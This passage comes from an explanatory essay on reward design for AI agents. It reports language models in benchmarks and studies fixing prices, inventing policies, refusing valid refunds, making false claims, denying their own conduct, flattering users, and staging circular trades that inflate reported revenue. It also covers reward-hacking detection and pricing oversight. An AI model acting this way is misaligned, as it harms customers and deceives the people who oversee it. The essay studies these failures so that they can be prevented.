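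This can get the agent more clicks overall. Suppose each right-wing post raises the strong left user's chance of clicking a left-wing post by 3 percentage points (an invented figure). If the agent shows her 30 left-wing posts, it can expect 12 clicks. If it shows her 10 right-wing posts and then 20 left-wing ones, it can expect 15 clicks, 1 from the right-wing posts and 14 from the left-wing ones.

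The first right-wing post loses 0.3 of a click and adds 0.03 to every left-wing post after it, so it increases total clicks only if more than ten posts follow. An agent that looked only ten posts ahead would gain no clicks by polarising the user.

Adding up rewards over a short period therefore hides delayed harm, as it did for the discount agent, but it also leaves the agent little to gain from changing people. YouTube's agent adds up rewards over 4 to 10 hours, so it gets no direct credit for a taste that takes a month to develop. A later paper on this kind of recommender, *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), tries to account for longer sequences of choices. It multiplies the correction ratios for several successive recommendations, where Chen and colleagues correct for only one. This should help an agent learn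 about delayed effects, whether good or bad for the user.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also give a definition that designers could use as a test. An agent exploits "user tampering" if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences. In the calculation above, the agent would never show the strong left user a right-wing post if the post did not change her preferences. A designer with a simulator can train the agent twice, once with the effect and once without it, and compare the two policies. But the simulator must include the effect, and a designer will not have included a form of influence they have not thought of.

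The original experiment has the same limit. Kasirzadeh and Evans put the polarising effect into the simulation themselves and greatly simplified it, as they acknowledge. Their result shows that a standard learning algorithm can find and use such an effect, but not that one is available to real recommenders. A simple policy that recommended the first ten posts at random and then used only the most-clicked source earned a similar reward. This suggests that the company would have lost little by avoiding the manipulation, although the random posts would also have polarised some users by accident.

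Designers could reward the agent for the clicks that a separate model estimates the user would have made with her original preferences. The agent then gains nothing by changing her preferences. But if she becomes interested in politics for her own reasons, the model is out of date, and the agent will keep withholding articles she would now enjoy. Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2021 to estimate how far a recommender shifts people's preferences and to penalise the shift. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that it is difficult to tell a change the agent caused from one that would have happened anyway.

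### Language models that compete for approval

A language model has more ways to persuade people than a recommender does, because it writes the message itself and can make things up. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over customers, voters or social media users. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and posts from news articles. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 characters, each of whom chose between two messages.

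El and Zou trained the models to imitate whichever message most of the audience preferred. This is simpler than full reinforcement learning but pushes a model in the same direction. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table gives that version's results on new products, candidates and articles. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained one, minus 50 percentage points.

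| Task and harm | Model | Gain | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

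Harm rose in five of the six rows, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, a material the product description did not mention. El and Zou note that such a claim could break Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive trade practices. Populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also rose in both models.

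Success and harm are less closely connected than the paper's summary suggests. Its best-known figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, represents an increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of Qwen's posts. The summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. Llama's social media posts won more often and contained less disinformation, while Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading and won almost no extra customers.

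Nearly all the evidence comes from simulated audiences. Another language model, GPT-4o, classified messages as harmful or not, and people checked its accuracy. El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained Llama and one by the untrained version. In 520 of 925 cases (56 per cent), participants said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy, but they did not buy anything.

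*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* examines the risk that models trained on users' approval will learn to single out the people most open to manipulation.

Invented figures can illustrate the incentive behind this 2024 paper. Suppose one user in a hundred gives a thumbs-up when an assistant encourages a rash decision, and the other 99 give a thumbs-down. A model that encouraged everyone would lose far more approval than it gained. But if it could identify the susceptible user from the conversation and encourage only her, it would gain her approval without losing anyone else's, and its average rating would rise. A reviewer who read conversations with 100 randomly chosen users would have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no susceptible users.

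### ChatGPT's update of April 2025

The best-known commercial case of a reward that favoured approval is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

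OpenAI trains such models on a weighted combination of reward signals, based on criteria such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, meant in part to make better use of feedback, users' saved memories and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's answers.

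OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believes that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift. It also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general. OpenAI published neither the weights nor a test of each change's contribution, so outsiders cannot check this account.

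Invented scores show how such a combination could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are

honest: 0.7(1 − w) + 0.6w = 0.7 − 0.1w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The flattering answer wins once w exceeds 0.4. If two engineers separately test new signals that favour flattery equally, each at a weight of 0.25, both will see the honest answer win. If the company then adds both signals, their combined weight is 0.5 and the flattering answer wins, although nobody has changed the primary signal.

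Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. These impressions were OpenAI's only reason to hold back the update. It released the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

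OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two answers, and patterns of use. A model trained partly to earn approval should do well on these measures even if its answers are bad, so the tests could not have settled whether this model's answers were good. The testers' impressions were more independent evidence, because the model had not been trained to please them.

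The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results are good.

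### The case for engagement, and what to add to it

Engagement has merits as a reward. People usually click on things that interest them, and OpenAI still describes thumbs ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, partly because survey answers may fail to predict behaviour. Engagement data are also plentiful, which is why Meta rewarded clicks when it trained its advertising-text model. Later evidence has also weakened some criticisms of engagement-driven systems. Studies reviewed by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reached extreme political videos on YouTube through subscriptions or links from other sites, although many people had suspected that YouTube's recommendations led them there.

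Most critics want to supplement engagement, most often with surveys, rather than discard it. A platform asks a small number of users how they feel about particular items, trains a model to predict the answers, and adds the predictions to its ranking. Milli and colleagues report on a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many platforms already do this and that it can improve user retention. But survey answers are scarce, so engagement still dominates. Predicted answers are also a proxy, and an agent may find items for which the prediction is too high. A company that adds predicted answers to a reward should keep some real answers out of the reward and use them as a guardrail metric.

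Optimising for survey answers can also conflict with advertising revenue, which rises when people stay on a platform longer. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, since a study by Piccardi and colleagues (cited by Milli and colleagues) found that moving hostile posts lower in people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how often they liked and shared posts.

Designers could also reward a delayed outcome, such as whether the customer is still using the service next month. This would penalise the clips that annoy the customer in the opening example, if they eventually drive her away. But it would reward the transfer gossip, because a customer who has come to follow it closely will probably return.

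Rewards that companies describe as long-term may give little weight to later results. Rawat describes an agent at Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform, that helps rank new products by their "lifetime value". In a one-week live test, the agent raised the sales value of new products by 18 per cent compared with ranking by predicted clicks. But its discount factor is 0.5 per day, so a sale a week later counts for less than 1 per cent of a sale today.

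A company can also measure delayed outcomes without putting them in the reward. It usually does this with a *holdout group*, a random sample of customers who stay on an older or simpler system for a long time. Analysts compare this group with other customers over months, while the agent can keep adding up rewards over hours, so it gains little from slow changes in people's tastes.

Twitter kept a holdout group of this kind. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) compares users with the normal ranked timeline to a control group whose timeline stayed in reverse-chronological order. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), the experiment involved about two million users and found that the ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that it favoured extreme groups. Twitter could not have learned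 either result from its engagement figures alone.

Holdouts can also show that a feared effect is absent or too small to detect. In a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues, the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on how users felt about their political opponents over periods of up to three months. Milli and colleagues point out that such experiments miss effects on the whole platform. If writers learn that angry posts do well, people in the holdout group will read angrier posts too, and the difference between the groups will understate the ranking's effect.

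Even so, a holdout group is the most direct way to separate natural changes in taste from those that an agent causes. Because customers are assigned at random, changes unrelated to the agent should affect both groups equally. If 20 per cent of the video app's ordinary customers want transfer gossip after six months, compared with 12 per cent of the holdout group, the agent has probably created the extra 8 percentage points of demand. The company would still have to decide whether those customers are better off.

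## Agents rewarded for profit alone

Profit has an advantage over clicks or watch time as a reward because it already subtracts many costs. An agent that buys too much stock or discounts too heavily earns less. But profit counts only what the company itself pays and receives. It leaves out what customers lose when prices are too high, and a false statement or a broken law reduces it only if it leads to a fine, a refund or a lost sale. An agent rewarded for profit alone can therefore gain from conduct the company would forbid.

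### How two agents can learn not to compete

Suppose two petrol stations on the same road, A and B, each let an agent choose a high or a low price every week. Each agent's reward is its own station's profit. The table gives invented weekly profits in thousands of euros, with station A's first.

| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| A charges high | 10, 10 | 2, 13 |
| A charges low | 13, 2 | 5, 5 |

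In any single week, A earns more by charging low, whether B charges high (13 against 10) or low (5 against 2). The same is true for B. Two agents that consider only the current week will both charge low and earn 5 each, which is the competitive result.

Agents that also count later weeks can do better. Suppose both follow this rule: charge high if the two prices matched last week, and charge low if they did not. As long as neither departs from the rule, each earns 10 a week. If A undercuts B, it earns 13 that week. The prices no longer match, so both stations charge low the next week and earn 5, and then both return to the high price. Undercutting gains A 3 in the first week and loses it 5 in the second, so it pays only if

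3 > 5γ

that is, if the discount factor γ is below 0.6. B's low price in the second week punishes A for the cut. B has no reason to hold back, because once A is charging low, B also earns more by charging low.

Nobody has to program this rule. A common method called Q-learning keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for each price in each situation, where the situation here is last week's pair of prices. After each week, the agent updates the estimate for the price it chose:

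new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + γ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new results replace old ones. The agent tries prices at random at first, then increasingly chooses the price with the highest estimate. If low profits keep following its price cuts, the estimate for cutting falls and the agent stops cutting prices, without ever exchanging a message with the other agent.

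### Evidence from simulated markets

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two Q-learning agents sold similar products and chose among 15 prices. They remembered only the previous round and used a discount factor of 0.95. The researchers measured the *profit gain*:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

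A gain of 0 means full competition, and a gain of 1 means the agents earn as much as a perfect cartel. For the petrol stations, an average profit of 9 would be a gain of 0.8. Calvano and colleagues found that pairs of agents typically reached a gain between 0.7 and 0.9. In one comparison, the gain fell from 0.85 with two firms to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

The researchers also forced one agent to cut its price, to find out what was keeping prices high. The other agent cut its own price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back over several rounds. The forced cut nearly always lost money overall. This response is evidence of punishment, whereas high prices alone would not have been.

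Agents can also earn collusive profits through a simpler mechanism, a shared learning bias. Dou et al. (2025) simulated reinforcement learning agents that trade in a financial market. When few trades were random and prices responded weakly to information, the agents learned to return to competition whenever the asset's price moved too far from its collusive level. In other conditions, they shared a bias that made them give up aggressive trades too early after a few bad results. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, warns that such collusion can make a market less liquid, so that it is harder to trade without moving the price.

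The main practical objection is that these agents learn slowly. Calvano and colleagues' agents needed about 850,000 rounds on average before their behaviour settled. That would take more than 2,000 years at one price a day, or about 20 months at one price a minute. A company could train its agent in a simulator first, but a real rival might respond differently from the simulated one. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes a second objection, raised by Fish and colleagues, that competitors may be able to exploit such agents.

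The simulated markets are also much simpler than real ones. Demand is usually stable, there are few sellers, and they all use the same algorithm. Calvano and colleagues varied the costs, demand and number of firms and still found prices above the competitive level, but no simulation can show how often such prices occur in practice.

### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for the effect in a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. The researchers had detailed price records but no list of the stations that bought the software, so they inferred which ones had adopted it. They measured how often each station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if several of these measures changed abruptly.

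Adoption raised margins by about 9 per cent on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted, and rose by about 28 per cent when both did. The rise began roughly a year after adoption.

Some of the supposed adopters may have changed their pricing for another reason, such as a new manager. A well-run station might also be both more likely to buy the software and more profitable anyway. To address this second problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from adoption by the rest of its brand, since a decision at headquarters depends less on local conditions. The pattern across markets also suggests that the gains didn't come just from better pricing. If they had, stations without competitors should have gained too, as should stations that were the only adopters in their markets.

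The year's delay is consistent with agents slowly learning to avoid price wars. But Assad and colleagues could not inspect the software. It may have used reinforcement learning, or it may have followed a rule written by a person, such as "match any price cut at once", which would have a similar effect on customers.

### Pricing by language models

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer avoided slow learning by using language models to set prices, since these need no training for a particular market. In their main experiments, two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds in a market like Calvano and colleagues'. Each agent received past prices and profits as text and an instruction to maximise its user's long-run profit. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level.

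Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose. One version warned the agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability. Another reminded them that they would usually sell more by pricing below the competitor. Prices were lower with the second version but still above the competitive level. The agents' written plans suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars.

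Later results differ in size and form. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports an average profit gain of only about 0.20 for agents told to maximise profit, and the gain varied considerably between runs. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that agents choosing how much of several products to sell divided the products between them. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Keppo and colleagues (2026) that collusion weakens when the agents differ from each other as much as they would in real use.

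### What the law covers

Competition law is mainly about agreements. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union both forbid rivals from agreeing on prices or dividing up customers. Li and colleagues point out that such an agreement is illegal even if nobody carries it out. A company can normally set its own prices, or match a rival's on its own initiative, without breaking the law. The two petrol stations could therefore charge cartel prices without making any agreement.

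Some newer laws deal with pricing software directly. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, bans companies from using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting the algorithm's prices. The law targets rivals who use the same tool, so it does not clearly cover two agents that learned separately.

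A company cannot defend illegal conduct by saying that an agent did it. The law firm Linklaters reports that the United Kingdom's competition authority starts from the position that consumer law applies whether a person or a bot makes the decision. A company can therefore break the law if its agent invents a refund policy, even if no employee knew.

### Telling a language model to maximise profit

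Telling a language model to "maximise profit" is different from training it on profit. The Q-learning agents' policies changed in response to the profits they earned, whereas a language model given this instruction keeps the same parameters however much money it makes. Tests of such models show how an already trained model acts on an under-specified objective. They cannot show that reinforcement learning on profit caused the behaviour, because the models' developers had trained them on other rewards and on large amounts of human writing. To establish that, a researcher would have to train a model on profit and compare it with the original, much as El and Zou did with audience approval in *Moloch's Bargain*.

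Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School ran the best-known test of this kind with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in realistic business operations. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes how twenty commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-5.1, each ran a vending-machine business for a simulated year. Some worked alone, while others shared a market with three rivals they could email. Each started with $500 and a few snacks and drinks, and had to find suppliers, set prices and deal with complaints. Their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade misconduct.

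Some agents refused refunds by describing defects as normal product variation or inventing company policies. Three agents formed a cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member found another undercutting the agreed prices and called this a "declaration of war".

The agents also paid $2 a day and a charge for the text they processed, so careful thought cost money. Soltes says their reasoning logs showed that they went from weighing each refund request to dismissing most of them, often without review. An agent that perfectly optimised its account balance might do the same, because a dollar spent deciding whether to pay a refund reduces the balance as much as a dollar refunded. Ignoring the request is the cheapest response unless customers later buy less.

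### How often it happened

*Robber Bots*, a working paper by Soltes and Jung with Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, gives examples of misconduct but does not measure how common each kind was, according to Li and colleagues. Their own study, which Petersson co-wrote, measured this for one part of the simulation, the emails that agents sent each other. They examined 2,583 emails from 20 simulated years in shared markets, involving 13 models. Another language model classified each email, and a program compared factual claims with the simulation's records.

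They classed an email as misaligned if it contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion, and 12.6 per cent of the emails did. About 65 per cent of these were false claims and about 21 per cent were collusion, so roughly one email in 40 tried to coordinate prices or divide the market. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. An email counted as collusion even if the recipient refused. Agreements to share a supplier's minimum order did not count, since they need not affect what customers pay.

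The rate of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5 to 38.1 per cent across models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, but it also classified the emails. The ranking is unreliable because some models sent as few as 21 emails in total. A large share of the misaligned emails from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were explicit proposals to collude. More capable models, judged by their profits when working alone, were neither more nor less likely to send misaligned emails.

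Neither study gives a rate for refused customer refunds or invented policies, because emails between agents cannot show how often these happened. Only these two kinds of conduct could be meaningfully compared between agents working alone and agents in a shared market, since an agent on its own has no rival to collude with. Li and colleagues do compare profits. Across 12 models, the average was $3,076 alone and $1,447 in a shared market, so any price-fixing did not protect the agents' profits from competition.

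Soltes says that the misconduct "was not an accident" and that the agents did it deliberately to increase profit. Li and colleagues' evidence supports this better for collusion than for false claims. They had reasoning records for 218 misaligned emails. None of the records for the 131 false claims confirmed an intention to mislead, but 33 of the records for the other 87 emails did, mostly in cases of collusion. The records only summarised the models' reasoning, so the true numbers may be higher.

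Many false claims may have come from poor record-keeping. The agent could have checked all 137 of its false claims about payments with its banking tool, and it made most of them within a simulated day of looking at its transactions. A ban on lying may do little to stop an agent that doesn't check whether its statements are true.

The odds of a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high when the other agent had recently sent one, and 1.58 times as high when the sender was low on stock. The low-stock result was weaker when other models classified the emails. Falling revenue had no detectable effect, but that test covered only 196 emails.

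### Later versions of the test

Andon Labs has run versions of this simulation, called Vending-Bench, since 2025. Early agents were often too incompetent to pursue profit ruthlessly. In one run described in *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock its machine, decided to close the business and objected when the daily fees continued. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that agents running real businesses regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and that none made a meaningful profit. By 2026, Futurism reported, Claude Opus 4.6 was coordinating prices in the simulation and sending competitors to expensive suppliers, which it later denied.

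A test reported in August 2026 put Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in the same market. Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine* and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* both rely on an earlier TechCrunch account. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to accept a minimum price of $2.15, then charged $2.14. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 price agreements, compared with 2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 for Kimi K3. Claude Opus 5 also invented quotes from rival suppliers and ignored valid refund requests, and it finished with an average balance of $11,182, a record for the benchmark. The agents could complain to a simulated management, which sent the same automatic reply every time and never acted.

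Under the instructions, each model had to earn more than the others as well as make a profit. In the petrol example, suppose each agent's reward is its own profit minus its rival's. If both charge high prices, each scores 0. If one undercuts the other, it scores 11. Breaking a price agreement is the best choice even for an agent that considers later weeks, because the punishment leaves both at 0, the same score as keeping the agreement. The 11 broken agreements may therefore reflect the instruction more than they reflect Claude Opus 5. They are also a poor measure of harm to customers, who benefit when a price-fixing agreement collapses. The invented quotes and ignored refunds are clearer failures.

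*CoffeeBench* (2026) describes how agents can raise their reported revenue without doing any useful business. Two agents ran coffee roasters and had a revenue target. When both were GPT-6 Astra, they sold each other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each could then report $30,000 of revenue, though neither was better off. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the second roaster, it declined the trade because the trade had no economic substance. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted in most runs, but each pairing was run only three times.

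Changing the target from revenue to net income did not stop the two GPT-6 Astra agents when the accounting rules let them keep the purchased coffee on their books at $1,000 a kilogram. If the coffee that each firm sold had cost it $10 a kilogram, each would report a profit of $29,700 and hold 30 kg of coffee valued at $30,000. If the rules required each firm to value that coffee at the market price of about $17 a kilogram, it would have to write off about $29,500, which would erase almost all of its profit. A company that uses profit as a reward should therefore check how its accounts calculate it.

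### Prohibitions

The simplest remedy for a language model is to add the missing rules to its instructions. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models that people had told to cheat, for example when reporting the result of a die roll. The models were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Task-specific prohibitions reduced cheating but usually did not eliminate it. General statements based on the developers' own ethics policies had a negligible to moderate effect, according to Scientific American. A company would therefore do better to write "do not discuss retail prices with competitors" than "act ethically".

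These models were resisting or obeying a person who wanted them to cheat, not choosing to cheat for profit. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* is closer to the vending-machine case. It describes agents that ran simulated businesses with email, telephone and customer records, and broke EU rules on AI and data protection even when instructed to comply.

Explicit rules also work badly when agents collude through prices alone. A rule such as "Do not fix prices" gives little guidance to an agent that never contacts its rival and has learned only that cutting prices lowers its profits.

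### Fines

A designer who trains an agent can subtract a fine from its reward. At the petrol stations, collusion earns each agent 5 a week more than competition. If a check catches it with probability q each week and the fine is F, collusion stops being the better result for the agents when

qF > 5

With a 2 per cent chance of detection, the fine must exceed 250, which is half a year's profit at the high price. In a simulator, the designer can see every price, so they can charge a much smaller fine every time.

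Deciding what to penalise is harder. Suppose the designer subtracts 6 from each agent's reward whenever both charge high. That leaves them 4 each, less than the 5 they earn by competing. But the agents could take turns charging high while the other charges low. Each would then earn 2 one week and 13 the next, an average of 7.5, and never pay a fine. Fining an agent for every week it charges the high price would prevent this, but only if the designer knows which prices are too high, and a fair price rises with the cost of fuel.

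*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol) tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants that had to follow environmental rules. It found that stating the penalty could turn a legal duty into a cost-benefit calculation, which sometimes favoured breaking the rule, though models differed in how they responded. A company that wants its agent never to break a law should therefore state the law as a constraint, without mentioning the penalty.

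It is also unclear who should be fined. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) notes that coordination can be hard to attribute to one agent, and that people can easily copy or modify an agent. A fine is unlikely to change much unless it reduces the agent's training reward or is charged to the company that runs the agent.

### Limits on what the agent may do

A company can also remove the agent's means of misconduct, so that its conduct depends less on its training or on how it interprets its instructions.

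| Conduct | Possible limit | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Price-fixing by email | Block messages to competitors | Collude through prices alone |
| Punishing price cuts | Hide competitors' prices, or cap the margin | Infer a rival's price cut from lost sales |
| Refusing valid refunds | Let a separate system decide refunds | Discourage customers from applying |
| Circular trades | Require approval for prices far from the market's | Use many smaller price differences |

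Each limit has a drawback. An agent that can't see competitors' prices may fail to match a fair price cut. Hiding prices would also achieve little at the petrol stations, because a station that charges the high price and earns 2 instead of 10 can tell that its rival has undercut it. Undercutting would be harder to detect in a market where sales vary a lot from week to week. Lowering the discount factor below 0.6 would also remove the incentive to collude in this example, but the agent would then neglect other delayed effects, such as the full-price sales that the shop's discounts lost.

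In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez tested three kinds of supervision on pricing agents in a simulated two-firm market. The supervisor could log the prices, ask the agent to revise them once, or veto them. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level, and asking for a revision brought DeepSeek-Chat V3's below it. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level under all three. A company that replaces the model behind its pricing agent therefore can't assume the old controls will work on the new one.

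## Testing the reward before launch and deciding when to stop optimising

Before launching an agent, a company can run five tests on its reward, starting with the cheapest and safest. Each test misses some problems that another may catch. Even a reward that passes all five can do harm if the company optimises it too hard, so the designer also has to decide when to stop optimising.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
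|---|---|---|
| Compute the best policy in a small exact model | The behaviour that the reward favours most | Anything the designer left out of the model |
| Train in a simulator and read the highest-scoring behaviour | Loopholes nobody thought of | Reactions that the simulator lacks |
| Train at several strengths and compare the reward with an independent measure | The point where further optimisation does harm | Harm that the independent measure also omits |
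| Estimate the policy's value from logged data | Poor results with real customers, at no risk to them | Actions and situations missing from the log |
| Run a limited live trial | Actual results | Rare, slow or market-wide harm |

### Small models and simulators

In a small enough model, the designer can calculate exactly which policy earns the most reward. Suppose each of the shop's customers is either fresh or tired of messages, and the agent sends each customer either two or six messages a week. The figures are invented.

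| Customer this week | Messages | Opens | Customer next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 2 | 0.5 | Fresh |
| Fresh | 6 | 1.0 | Tired |
| Tired | 2 | 0.2 | Fresh |
| Tired | 6 | 0.4 | Tired |

Sending two messages every week earns 0.5 opens a week. Sending six every week earns 1.0 in the first week and 0.4 in each later one. The best policy alternates between six and two, averaging 0.6. A designer would miss this policy by comparing only constant volumes. Having found it, the designer can ask whether the shop wants to tire its customers every other week. Dynamic programming, a standard method, does the same calculation for models with thousands of states. But the result reflects only what the designer included in the model, and this one doesn't allow customers to unsubscribe.

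A simulator can include more detail, and the agent can find policies in it that nobody could list in advance. The designer should sort the simulated runs by reward and study the top ones. Anyone who watched the highest-reward runs in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulator would have noticed the car parked on the ramp, even though the average speed looked good.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built six automated detectors of reward hacking and tested them on 2,156 training episodes that experts had labelled. The detectors caught 82 per cent of the episodes with reward hacking, and 78 per cent of the episodes they flagged were real cases. However, some detectors compare the proxy reward with a score for the true objective, and few companies have such a score.

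Simulators can also overstate gains. Rawat describes how Meta used one to choose a version of its bidding agent. The simulator covered 100 kinds of advertising campaign, and each version ran 1,000 simulated campaigns. Meta tried several weights for a penalty that discouraged the agent from relying on bids its logs did not cover. With a weight of 0.1, the agent learned steadily and beat the existing system by more than 0.5 per cent. With a weight of 1, it hardly improved, and with a weight of 0.01 or no penalty, its results swung abruptly. Meta launched the version with a weight of 0.1, which gained only about 0.17 per cent in live tests. If the simulated and live figures measure the same thing, the simulator overstated the gain about threefold.

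### Comparing the reward with an independent measure

Next, the engineer trains several versions of the agent at increasing strength, for example through longer training, a larger network or a weaker penalty. The engineer plots each version's proxy reward next to a measure that was not used in training. The shop could ask staff to judge 200 of each version's decisions. If the share they approve starts to fall while the reward is still rising, the engineer should go back to an earlier version. AdLlama's developers chose their version in a similar way.

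The measure has to be truly independent of the training reward, unlike the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI used both to train and to test the flattering ChatGPT update.

Small samples also make the turning point hard to find. If staff approve about 70 per cent of 200 decisions, the margin of error is roughly 6 percentage points, so a fall from 72 to 69 per cent could be due to chance. The plot covers only the strengths the engineer tried, so it can fail to show a sudden shift like those in Pan and colleagues' simulators.

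### Estimating results from old logs

A company can also use records of its old system to estimate how a new policy would have done. This is called *counterfactual evaluation*. It requires the old system to have made some of its choices at random and to have logged the probability of each one. The analyst then gives more weight to the logged choices that the new policy would make more often:

estimated value = average of [π(a|s) / β(a|s)] × reward

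The ratio is the one in YouTube's correction, with π for the new policy and β for the old system.

Suppose the shop's current system picks 80 per cent of shoppers at random and offers them 10 off. They bring in an average margin of 4.2 each, and the other shoppers bring in 4.0. The shop wants to know what would happen if it offered the discount to only half of its shoppers. Each logged shopper with a discount gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each one without gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. With 1,000 logged shoppers, the estimate is

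(800 × 0.625 × 4.2 + 200 × 2.5 × 4.0) / 1,000 = 4.1

The same weights work for any other quantity in the log, such as complaints, so the analyst can check guardrail metrics too.

Uneven weights make the estimate less precise. Analysts measure this with the *effective sample size*, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 640, so the 1,000 logged shoppers are about as informative as 640 shoppers who had experienced the new policy.

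The method fails for actions that the old system never took. If it never offered 30 off, β is zero, the ratio is undefined, and there are no reactions to that offer to reweight. A forecasting model can estimate how shoppers would respond, but only by assuming that their responses to smaller discounts are a good guide. Rare actions are almost as bad. If the old system offered 30 off to one shopper in a thousand and the new policy offers it to everyone, that one shopper has a weight of 1,000, and the estimate depends on whether she happened to buy.

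Long sequences of decisions make this worse, because the analyst multiplies the ratios. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten logged actions, the sequence has a weight of 1,024. Engineers often cap the weights, which makes the results steadier but biased. YouTube caps them in training, and when its engineers raised the cap from about 20 to about 148, watch time fell by 0.52 per cent.

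The randomness that makes this possible also costs money. To collect data for its bidding agent, Meta varied its bids at random, typically by about 5 per cent, on a fraction of its traffic for two weeks. Rawat reports that this reduced performance by about half a per cent.

### How logged data can pick the wrong policy

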